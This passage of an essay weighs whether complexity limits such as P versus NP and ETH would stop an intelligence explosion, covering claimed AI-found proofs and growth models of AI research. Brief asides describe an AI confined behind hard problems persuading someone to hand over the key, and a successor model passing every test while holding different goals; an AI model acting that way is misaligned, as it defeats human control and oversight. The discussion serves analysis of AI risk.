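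Researchers have also found the exact shortest tour for a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, but the solver could rule out vast groups of them without checking each one. The computation still took the equivalent of about 136 years on a single processor. Even so, the example shows that the number of possible solutions is a poor guide to how hard a particular case is.

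Sceptics can point out that some problems are hard in ordinary cases too. Cryptographers choose such problems deliberately, and SAT solvers make no useful progress against good modern ciphers. P ≠ NP alone does not guarantee that ciphers are secure, because it implies only that some cases are hard, and a secure cipher needs its typical keys to be hard to find. AI research could in principle be like codebreaking. But with a well-designed cipher, a nearly correct key is usually no better than a random one, so a codebreaker cannot tell whether they are getting closer. AI researchers can measure small improvements and build on them, and have made their progress so far this way.

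An attacker may also avoid the hard problem. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed how the US National Security Agency got past encryption without solving the mathematics behind it. As Gwern recounts, the agency intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapped cables, and obtained keys by legal orders or theft. An AI confined by one of Adams's hard problems might persuade somebody to give it the key.

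### Answers that are good enough

By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. On a 10,000-kilometre route, that is less than five extra kilometres. Removing that last fraction of a per cent can take an enormous amount of computing, which a delivery company would rarely have reason to pay for.

Walsh anticipated this reply. He accepted that much of AI uses rules of thumb to solve problems that are intractable in the worst case, but argued that those rules have fundamental limits too. He is right, as an example from SAT shows. If each condition in a SAT formula involves exactly three different variables, setting every variable by tossing a coin meets seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method, including any that a superintelligence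 might use, can guarantee a noticeably larger share on every formula. This holds even for formulas where some setting would meet all the conditions. But this result also concerns the worst case, and on industrial formulas SAT solvers often find settings that meet every condition.

Naam's example of protein folding has since become evidence against him. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In simplified models where the chain lies on a grid, finding the fold with the lowest energy is NP-hard. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes in the field's blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It had learned from known structures and from the sequences of related proteins, so it did not need to search every possible fold. Real proteins are also unusually easy cases, because evolution favours chains that fold quickly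 and reliably.

AlphaFold is less dependable for proteins with few known relatives, and predicting a shape is much easier than simulating a drug's effects throughout the body, which Naam also mentions. Even so, the hardness of the general problem was a poor guide to how well a machine could handle the cases people cared about.

People can also change the problem. Gwern's example is a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a human. Its owner can put barcodes on the floor so that it always knows where it is. AI researchers can likewise abandon a design that is too hard to improve and try another.

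### More hardware, better methods and the ceiling

Gwern objects that Naam's calculation gives the AI a fixed amount of computing power, when a capable AI could earn, buy or take more. How much this helps depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the input size, n. If a method takes n² steps, a million times more hardware lets it handle inputs a thousand times larger in the same time. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same hardware adds only about 20 to n, so Gwern's objection is weak in that case.

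When a problem takes exponential time, better algorithms can help much more than better machines. For 3-SAT with n variables, the best known methods take about 1.31ⁿ steps in the worst case, while brute force takes 2ⁿ. In the time brute force needs for 100 variables, such a method could handle more than 250, ignoring fixed overheads. With a million times more hardware, brute force could handle only 120. Both methods are exponential, so the improvement is compatible with P ≠ NP and ETH. Yampolskiy's claim that further gains would come from hardware instead of intelligence therefore does not follow.

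P ≠ NP does not imply that the ceiling on intelligence is near human level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that an explosion might level off well below the ultimate limits of intelligence, because it could first exhaust what silicon chips or neural networks can do. That would suggest a finite explosion, perhaps a modest one, but the ceiling would depend on chips and networks rather than on P ≠ NP. Yampolskiy himself, after collecting a long list of limits, concluded that we are probably very far from them and that a machine approaching them would still look superintelligent to us.

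Gwern also compares humans with other animals to argue that diminishing returns need not prevent a decisive advantage. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans went to the Moon and drove many other species to extinction.

### The same limits apply to people

If P ≠ NP, humans can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently either. Scott Aaronson, quoted by Gwern, observes that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution. In Go, for example, working out who will win on arbitrarily large boards is at least as hard as any problem in NP. DeepMind's programs don't play perfectly even on the standard board, but they easily beat the best human players.

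A small advantage can also grow when it applies many times. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of about 2882 with a 2016 chess program rated 3358. The ratings give the program an expected score of 94% per game. If every game ended in a win or a loss, it would win more than 99.8% of five-game matches. An AI could also have advantages that complexity theory does not address, such as the ability to copy itself. A million copies of a good human researcher could do a great deal of research, even though they would not make any NP-hard problem easy.

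The same point limits what we can conclude from a more careful argument about mathematics. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, argue that open questions will remain hard for computers to settle for essentially the same reason they are hard for people. They treat finding proofs as deciding which statements follow from a fixed set of axioms, and no algorithm can decide every case when the axioms are rich enough for ordinary mathematics.

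Dean and Naibo then examine three successes of automated mathematics and classify all of them as refined brute force. In one, a SAT solver showed that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no three of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², but that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. They point out that results like this have a simple logical form, because finding one finite object is enough to establish them. Far more ambitious results have since been claimed for AI systems, including in hundreds of machine-written manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026. Even if proof discovery is inherently hard, machines could become much better at it than people.

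### The sceptics' best reply

Sceptics can argue that returns diminish without relying on the theorem. Felten did so in 2018, in the second post of his series for Princeton CITP, using chess programs as his example. Over more than thirty years, their computing power and algorithms improved exponentially, but their Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line. He suggests that machine design may follow the same pattern. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time T it will have grown roughly as T log T, only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten, who has studied complexity theory in depth, finds such diminishing returns very plausible. He doesn't claim to have proved that they apply to machine design, but he argues that believers in an explosion have to explain why it would be different.

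This is a much better argument than one from P ≠ NP, because it concerns how performance improves in practice. But it has the same weakness as the survey Thorstad cites, because the straight line depends on measuring chess ability in Elo points.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues instead that extra computing power helps greatly with well-structured problems, such as chess, coding and proving theorems, but much less in open-ended environments where nobody can define the best outcome. Collecting meaningful data about such environments takes work in the physical world. This is a plausible limit on what a superintelligence could do, but it is less of an obstacle to self-improvement, because much of AI research consists of coding and mathematics, where, by the essay's own argument, computing power helps greatly.

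Both forms of the reply have become part of the wider case for diminishing returns. Only measurements of AI research can show whether returns diminish fast enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, and a proof of P ≠ NP would add very little to that evidence.

### Undecidable problems

Some problems have no general method of solution, however long a computer runs. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Walsh notes that no improvement in performance will make such problems solvable. Yampolskiy replies that a machine can be superintelligent without solving them, since people can't solve them either.

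In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson explains why impossibility in this sense is the wrong place to look for a limit on AI. In principle, a machine could hold a convincing conversation of limited length by using an absurdly large but finite table, with a good reply to everything anyone might have said so far. Someone who thinks a machine could never pass for human in conversation must therefore argue that no program of reasonable size and speed could do it, which is a claim about complexity. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for that claim, and little hope of proving it with present mathematics even if it is true.

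Undecidability might instead hinder self-improvement by preventing an AI from checking its own successor. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) presents a related result, that an agent with limited resources cannot in general certify from within that it or its successor is generally intelligent. It concludes that self-improvement plans that depend on such a certificate are ill-posed, but allows that an agent could still improve its measured performance on tasks it has seen. Human developers also work without a proof, testing a new model on a sample of tasks before releasing it. The lack of proof is more worrying for safety, because a successor could pass every test and still have different goals.

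### Mahoney's bound

In 2008 the programmer Matt Mahoney tried to define self-improving software mathematically and found what looks like a severe limit on it. His argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Suppose a program writes an improved version of itself, which writes another, and so on. You can describe the nth version by giving the first version and the number n, since anyone could then run the sequence and stop at n. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so after a million generations the shortest description of the latest version is only about 20 bits longer than that of the first, apart from a fixed overhead. Yampolskiy took this to mean that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

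The bound applies only to a program that gets no information from outside. Mahoney said on the SL4 mailing list that he wanted to make this distinction, and that machine learning, human education and evolution would not count as recursive self-improvement. The bound does not apply to an AI that reads papers or runs experiments in the world.

Even a closed program with low Kolmogorov complexity can be very capable. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky points out that a few hundred bits might be enough to write down the laws of physics, and that a computer with unlimited memory could run those laws until they produced a universe full of civilisations. The whole universe would still have a complexity of only a few hundred bits, whereas a long string of random noise has a very high complexity and can do nothing. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity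 and recursive self improvement* adds that the bound ignores running time, and a program can improve by finding a faster way to do the same thing. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, started with the rules of Go, learned only by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human.

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, lists another objection: an agent that could reliably produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yudkowsky answers that, by this reasoning, Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. Programmers also regularly lose to the chess programs they write.

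### Why quantum computers are not a way out

Few complexity theorists expect quantum computers to escape the limits on solving NP-hard problems, although Yampolskiy suggested in 2017 that switching to quantum computing would avoid most of the limits that complexity theory imposes. A quantum computer can enter a state that combines every possible answer, which is why people often say it tries them all at once. But measuring that state yields just one answer, and it will be a random one unless the algorithm first makes the wrong answers cancel out.

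In 1996, Lov Grover found a general quantum algorithm that reduces a search through 2ⁿ candidates to about 2^(n/2) steps. With the same number of steps, a quantum computer could handle twice as many variables as brute force on an ordinary one, but the number of steps still grows exponentially. Researchers have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it can only test candidates. A faster method would have to exploit some structure in the problem. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring whole numbers does this, but most experts do not think that factoring is NP-hard. Nobody has proved that SAT has no structure a quantum algorithm could exploit, so the limit on quantum computers, like P ≠ NP, is expected but not proved.

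Quantum computers should be much better than classical computers at simulating molecules, because molecules are quantum systems. So quantum computers could help with some of the chemistry in Naam's essay even if they never solve an NP-hard problem efficiently.

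## What each answer to P versus NP would change

A proof that P ≠ NP would add little to the debate about an intelligence explosion, because most people on both sides already believe it. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, polled researchers and found that 61% thought P ≠ NP in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Gwern and Aaronson assume it too, and argue that machines could far surpass people even so.

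A proof that P ≠ NP would help the sceptics more if it also ruled out algorithms that run only slightly slower than polynomial time, or showed that typical cases are hard. Neither result follows from P ≠ NP alone.

P = NP would be much bigger news, but it would matter in practice only if somebody also had a fast algorithm.

### If P equals NP

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a mathematical statement has a proof of a given length, n. If about n or n² steps were enough, he thought, a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. A computer can check a fully written proof quickly, so the question of whether a proof of that length exists is in NP. With a fast enough algorithm for NP problems, finding a proof would be nearly as easy as checking one. If a proof of P = NP supplied such an algorithm,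 it might also settle the other six problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

The same algorithm would find models of data. Suppose you have a million measurements and want to know whether any circuit with at most 10,000 components reproduces them. This is also an NP question, because you can check a proposed circuit by running it on the data. To find the smallest circuit that fits, you could lower the limit until the answer became "no" and then settle the circuit's components one at a time. Small models that fit a lot of data tend to predict new data well. Developers could also get the best possible weights for a neural network on demand. Much of AI research would no longer need a clever researcher, and an intelligence explosion would be easier to start.

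An intelligence explosion would not start by itself, however. The algorithm could find only answers that can be checked quickly, and checking whether a new design makes a better scientist may take months of experiments. The smallest model of the existing data also can't supply facts missing from the data.

P = NP would also help people who want to keep AI safe. It would give polynomial-time methods for two-layer questions, such as whether some controller of a given size obeys a given rule on every input of a given length. Today, developers can test a controller only on samples. With a practical algorithm, they could search for one that never breaks the rule. This would help them build a chosen goal into a system if someone could write that goal as a formal rule, but it would not help them choose the right goal.

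A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would break most of modern cryptography. An attacker could use it to work out the secret keys that protect bank transfers, software updates and the stored weights of AI models. Adams's proposal to confine an AI behind hard problems would fail completely.

All of this depends on the algorithm being practical. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but it needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of size 10. A proof might also show that a fast algorithm exists without identifying it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, one of the few prominent people who expect P = NP, thinks the proof will be of this kind and will not help anyone solve problems.

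People would still have an explicit algorithm in that case. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that runs every program side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and checks whatever answers they produce. If any program finds solutions to SAT problems in polynomial time, Levin's method does too. But each extra bit in that program's length roughly doubles the time the method takes. If the shortest fast program were 1,000 bits long, Levin's method would be about 10³⁰⁰ times slower than that program, so the proof would change nothing outside mathematics.

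### Five possible worlds

The question of whether P equals NP leaves out several possibilities that would matter more in practice. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, and illustrated them with a story about a teacher who wants to set the young mathematician Gauss a problem he can't solve. Three of them depend on whether one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes seems to be.

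| World | What is true there | Can the teacher embarrass Gauss? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something just as useful | No. Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check |
| Heuristica | Some cases of NP problems are hard, but typical ones are easy | Hardly. Finding a hard case takes the teacher about as long as solving it takes Gauss |
| Pessiland | Typical cases of some NP problems are hard, but there are no one-way functions | Yes, but the teacher doesn't know the answer either |
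| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Yes, and the teacher knows the answer in advance |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption works | Yes, and the teacher can tell the other pupils the answer in front of Gauss without his understanding |

A proof of P ≠ NP would leave open Heuristica, the world in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. For AI research, Heuristica would be nearly as good as Algorithmica, where NP problems are easy even in the worst case, because researchers don't pick problems for being unusually hard.

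Pessiland would support the sceptics' case better, but most cryptographers assume that we live in Cryptomania. Learning is limited there and in Minicrypt, because cryptographers can use any one-way function to build functions whose outputs look random to every efficient observer. No practical learner, however intelligent, could predict those outputs from examples. But these functions are artificial, and a superintelligence that could not predict them might still learn physics, biology or how to write software.

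Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog *Computational Complexity* with Gasarch, thinks people are now in a situation he calls "Optiland". He described it in the blog's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) as getting "most of the good implications of P=NP while our cryptographic codes remain unbreakable". Optiland is compatible with Cryptomania, which needs only some problems, such as codebreaking, to be hard in typical cases. In November, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) titled a post "Another Step Towards Optiland".

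If Fortnow is right, defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis already have much of what they would want from P = NP. But Optiland describes the problems that computers have handled so far, and the problems of designing a superintelligence may be harder.

### The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found the proof on 16 October and the company verified it the next day in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic published its own refutation hours after the announcement. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*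 (2026), Anthropic says that a Claude research model found the main algorithm without human input, on the same day as OpenAI's model.

Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH in 1999, are organising an independent review of OpenAI's proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. All three say their involvement does not certify the result. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but this is still enough to refute ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Stefan Szeider, of the Vienna University of Technology, expects the proof to survive, but says people still have to confirm that the statement the computer checked means the same as the paper's claim.

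*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the algorithm with an example small enough to check by hand. The example has three switches and two rules: switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules, and the task is to find that number without trying all eight. If the rules had no switch in common, you could count the solutions to each one separately and multiply, but both rules involve switch 2.

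The algorithm adds an imaginary dial, T, and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. For each setting of the switches, you give each rule a score and multiply the two scores, then add up the results over all the settings. The total is 5 − 2T. With the dial at 0, the rules are the original ones and the total is the number you want. With the dial at 1, the second rule no longer depends on switch 2, so the puzzle splits into two parts with 3 solutions and 1 solution, and the total is 3 × 1. Since the total changes along a straight line, you can use its value and slope at T = 1 to work back to 5 at T = 0.

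In a large formula, the straight line becomes a high-degree curve, and the parts never separate completely. The algorithm has to take readings at many dial positions and account for the remaining links at each. The best bound in OpenAI's paper comes from another method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

That bound is 2^(C n ln ln n / √(ln n)) steps for a formula with n variables, where C is a constant that the paper does not state. The exponent is n divided by something that grows without limit, though extremely slowly. It therefore eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which ETH says is impossible. A polynomial such as n³ is far smaller, because it equals 2^(3 log₂ n), whose exponent grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. With all the unstated constants set to 1, the step counts for 1,000 variables are roughly these:

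| Running time | Steps for 1,000 variables |
|---|---|
| n³, an ordinary polynomial | 10⁹ |
| 2^(n / log₂ n), an invented subexponential example | 10³⁰ |
| 1.307ⁿ, about the best earlier guarantee for 3-SAT | 10¹¹⁶ |
| 2^(n ln ln n / √(ln n)), the new bound | 10²²¹ |
| 2ⁿ, trying everything | 10³⁰¹ |

At this size, the new guarantee is much worse than the old one. Even with C = 1, it would overtake 1.307ⁿ only beyond about 10⁷⁹ variables. Dias and Lima calculate that with C = 3 it would beat brute force only beyond about 10¹²⁶ variables. By comparison, the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. They also worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable. That proof guarantees no improvement over brute force until the total number of variables and conditions takes more than a billion binary digits to write.

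A guarantee is only an upper limit on running time, so the algorithm may run faster than its proof shows. Other researchers may also improve it. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*, OpenAI says that the result "reopens questions about how much faster these tasks could become" but that practical gains will take much more research. Anthropic's paper states that its result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice.

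### What survives without ETH

Researchers had used ETH in hundreds of papers to show that other problems could not have fast solutions. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) find in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that most of those results need only a small correction. They propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. SH rules out methods that take 2^(L^c) steps, where L is the formula's length and c is a fixed number below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms do not contradict SH because they do not reduce the exponent to such a power of L, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) also notes.

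In the travelling salesman problem with cities on a flat map, for example, ETH ruled out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, where n is the number of cities. SH still rules out an exponent of n^0.49, or of n to any other fixed power below one half, so the theoretical obstacle is almost the same as before.

Some finer results that ETH implied no longer follow under SH. Suppose a company has k departments with k candidates each, and wants to pick one from each department so that everyone picked can work with everyone else. There are k^k possible teams, or 10²⁰⁰ for k = 100, and ETH implied that no method could do fundamentally better than trying them all. SH does not exclude a method that takes about 2^k steps, or 10³⁰ for k = 100. The new algorithms are not known to provide such a method, and Szeider has proposed keeping the old limit as a separate hypothesis.

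Brunner and colleagues also list what researchers could assume if SH fails too. A method for SAT with an exponent of √L would refute SH but would still be far from polynomial. Quasipolynomial methods would be faster still, with an exponent that is a power of log L. P = NP is the extreme case, in which the exponent is a constant multiple of log L. The claimed refutation of ETH would lower the exponent much less than any of these.

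Two other results from October follow a similar pattern. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reports that Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model, refuted two conjectures about problems already in P. One had held for decades that 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, takes essentially n² steps. The new method takes about n^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, ignoring overheads, that saves about 1% of the work.

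These results raise the supposed ceiling on intelligence only in theory. They matter more as evidence about how far to trust unproved claims of hardness, since researchers had generally accepted ETH. They also give a little reason to be less certain that P ≠ NP, but only a little, because P = NP would require a far greater improvement.

Faster methods for SAT could in principle weaken encryption. Williams asked OpenAI about this early on, and he says the company had checked and was reasonably confident that nothing broke. Aaronson noticed that cryptography was missing from the hundreds of papers OpenAI released on 6 October. His sources told him that AI companies had begun discreetly testing whether their latest internal models can break important codes. Breaking such a code would be a much more urgent security problem than refuting ETH, though it would not prove that we live outside Cryptomania,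 because cryptographers could switch to other codes.

### A faster way to multiply matrices

The result most directly relevant to AI is in one of nine more papers that OpenAI published on 24 November. It concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing time in training and running neural networks. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps to multiply two n × n tables of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that about n^2.81 steps are enough, and by 2024 other mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371.

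OpenAI claims that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the company presents a faster method and a proof that no method in the same arithmetic model can have a smaller exponent. It has formalised the main claims in Lean.

Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns takes 10¹² steps with the school method, about 3 × 10⁹ with an exponent of 2.371, and 10⁹ with an exponent of 2.25. These figures ignore overheads. The methods behind the record exponents of recent decades have such large overheads that nobody uses them, and chip designers build AI chips for the school method. If the new method had small overheads, it would act like a large increase in compute and could speed up AI research considerably. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but only a working program could show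 that the method is fast on real chips.

In the same paper, OpenAI also claims to have found a limit on how far the exponent can fall. Many researchers had hoped that it would turn out to be 2, which would make multiplying two large tables hardly more work than reading them. If OpenAI is right, the exponent can't be 2.

A second paper from the same day concerns the Fourier transform, which engineers use to process sound, images and radio signals. The standard fast method takes about n log n steps, and OpenAI claims to have reduced this to about n √(log n). For a signal with a million samples, that would cut the number of steps by a factor of at most about 4.5. In October, OpenAI claimed a much smaller improvement, to n (log n)^0.9999999999999, and Aaronson commented that he certainly didn't expect anyone to deploy it soon.

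### Proofs that some problems are hard

Other results from the autumn also support the sceptics. The most directly relevant to their argument is OpenAI's claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October. Subhash Khot's conjecture says that, for a certain kind of equation system, it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies even 1% of the equations when some assignment satisfies 99% of them.

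The conjecture implies limits on approximating many practical-looking problems. In Max Cut, for instance, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any noticeably larger share is NP-hard. This strengthens the premise that good approximations are sometimes as hard to find as perfect answers, although it again concerns the worst cases.

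The proof has a Lean certificate, and human experts have examined it more closely than most of the others. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with Khot and other specialists. She found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without AI help. By the end of October she understood it well enough to give a lecture titled "The Unique Games Conjecture – Proved (!!?)".

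On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the problem through two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both calculations involve far more products for larger tables, with more than six billion for a 13 × 13 table. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for calculating the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that none exist for the permanent.

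VP consists, roughly, of the formulas computable with polynomially many additions and multiplications, and VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) explains that in most number systems the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP. Showing that the permanent needs more than polynomially many steps would therefore separate the two classes. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, Anthropic's paper claims this even for methods that only approximate the permanent.

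Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long and comes with roughly 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI published its own proof about six hours later, using a partly different approach. Three independently written checking programs have accepted Anthropic's formal proof, but the company writes in its documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Human checking still matters because even a correct formal proof could establish something other than what the paper claims. OpenAI had already retracted one of its October results, on the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error.

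The claim is also a very large jump from August, when an OpenAI model proved that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least about n² log log n steps, only slightly more than the n² numbers in the table. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson called this the result that excited him most, but two readers objected that it used standard methods. One of them added that the same methods give similar bounds for formulas that are easy to compute, so they seemed unlikely to lead to a proof of VP ≠ VNP. If the new proofs are correct, the models found a different method within about three months.

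VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP, because the proofs concern methods that only add and multiply, whereas an ordinary program can also look at the individual digits of a number and use them to decide what to do next. The difficulty of computing the permanent also depends on the number system. If you only want to know whether the answer is odd or even, the determinant's minus signs make no difference, so the permanent is as easy to compute as the determinant. For the debate about an intelligence explosion, the result confirms that one particular calculation, the permanent, is as hard as experts thought, but building a better AI doesn't require calculating large permanents exactly.

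### How close a proof might be

A proof that P ≠ NP would have to rule out every possible fast method, including ones that look nothing like a search. Fortnow repeats Gasarch's made-up example of an algorithm for finding a large group of people in a network who all know one another. The algorithm ignores the people, calculates numbers called eigenvalues from the network as a whole, and compares the ones at certain prime-numbered positions. This method doesn't work, but a proof has to exclude infinitely many others that might be just as strange. Nobody can yet prove even that SAT takes more than n² steps.

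One common strategy for proving P ≠ NP is to show that SAT needs circuits whose size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length n. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* shows how far off such a proof still is. It uses a new satisfiability algorithm to give the first proof that a problem in E^NP, a much harder class than NP, needs circuits whose size grows faster than in proportion to n. The bound is about n √(log n), or roughly 3,200 components for a 1,000-bit input, ignoring constants.

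A faster algorithm for SAT weakens the sceptics' case about that problem, but it can also help to prove that other problems are hard. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a very hard problem had small circuits. A machine could then guess such a circuit, use the fast algorithm to check it for errors, and so solve the problem in less time than mathematicians have proved it must take. So the circuits can't be that small.

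In June 2026 Fortnow did not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, whether from people, machines or both. In October Aaronson took some comfort that OpenAI's results did not include one, since the company's model had solved roughly a tenth of the 4,000 or so open problems it was tried on. Root.cz reports that by late November, after the proofs about VP and VNP, he had written that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Varun Kanade of Oxford, quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, also thinks the new results may bring a proof closer, but that it will probably need new approaches.

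Aaronson has seen more recent evidence than Fortnow had in June, and the pace of events in the autumn makes confident statements about what will happen within a lifetime look risky. For now, calling a problem NP-hard is a strong warning that no polynomial-time method exists for it. A proof that P ≠ NP would make this certain for Max Cut and thousands of other problems, but it would not show that building a better AI is one of them.

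## Whether AI research speeds itself up

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Economists and AI researchers have reduced this balance to a few quantities and begun to estimate them, though AI companies hold most of the data they need.

### From a chain reaction to an equation

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the central quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning the extra thinking power an AI gains by using its thinking power to improve itself. He developed his earlier comparison of this process with a nuclear chain reaction, which grows when each neutron produces, on average, more than one new neutron by splitting atoms (k > 1).

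Enrico Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, with k at 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. At the same k without late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict when the reaction would start to sustain itself. Extrapolating from the earlier readings, which had levelled off each time, would have given no warning. Nobody yet understands intelligence well enough to make a similar prediction about AI.

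Yudkowsky described three outcomes, depending on k. If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For example, suppose an AI's improvement equals the natural logarithm of the effort it invests. With 1,000 units of effort, it gains about 6.908 units. If it reinvests them, the total gain rises only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system matters much. If k is far above 1, one system improves itself so quickly that it gets far ahead of everyone else.

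For the last case, he argues that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Humans have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI could. He admits that the evolutionary comparison is "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and the difficulty may change differently for engineers improving AI.

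In Bostrom's equation, intelligence improves at a rate equal to design effort divided by recalcitrance. But nobody can measure a unit of intelligence, so economists instead measure software efficiency, which is how much an AI company gets out of a given amount of compute.

### What happens after full automation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. A standard model of innovation then gives

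growth rate of A = c × L × A^(−1/r)

where c is a constant. The returns to research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The last factor shrinks as A rises, because researchers make the easy improvements first, and it shrinks faster when r is small. With a constant number of researchers, growth therefore slows down whatever the value of r.

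Now suppose AI does all of the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(1 − 1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are as follows.

| r | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | All later doublings |
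|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 40 months | Finished within about 41 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 75 months | Finished within about 110 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | Continue at the same pace forever |
| 0.5 | 24 months | More than 1,000 years | Each takes twice as long as the last |

A small difference in r matters enormously if it crosses 1. Above 1, the equation produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is impossible. At r = 2, the 51st doubling would take about one second, too little time to train a model or run an experiment. Software would by then be about 10¹⁵ times as efficient as at the start, but efficiency can't improve forever, since no program will ever match a top human expert on a pocket calculator's processor. In practice r must fall as software approaches its limits, so a value above 1 today implies that progress would accelerate for a while,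 but we can't infer from it how long the acceleration would last.

### Estimating the returns to research

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that r could well be high enough for progress to accelerate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) then tried to estimate how dramatic that acceleration would be. They start from the research behind Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, in which each doubling of research input went with about 1.4 doublings of the training efficiency of computer vision programs. They then adjust this figure step by step to fit a future in which AI does the research and compute stops growing.

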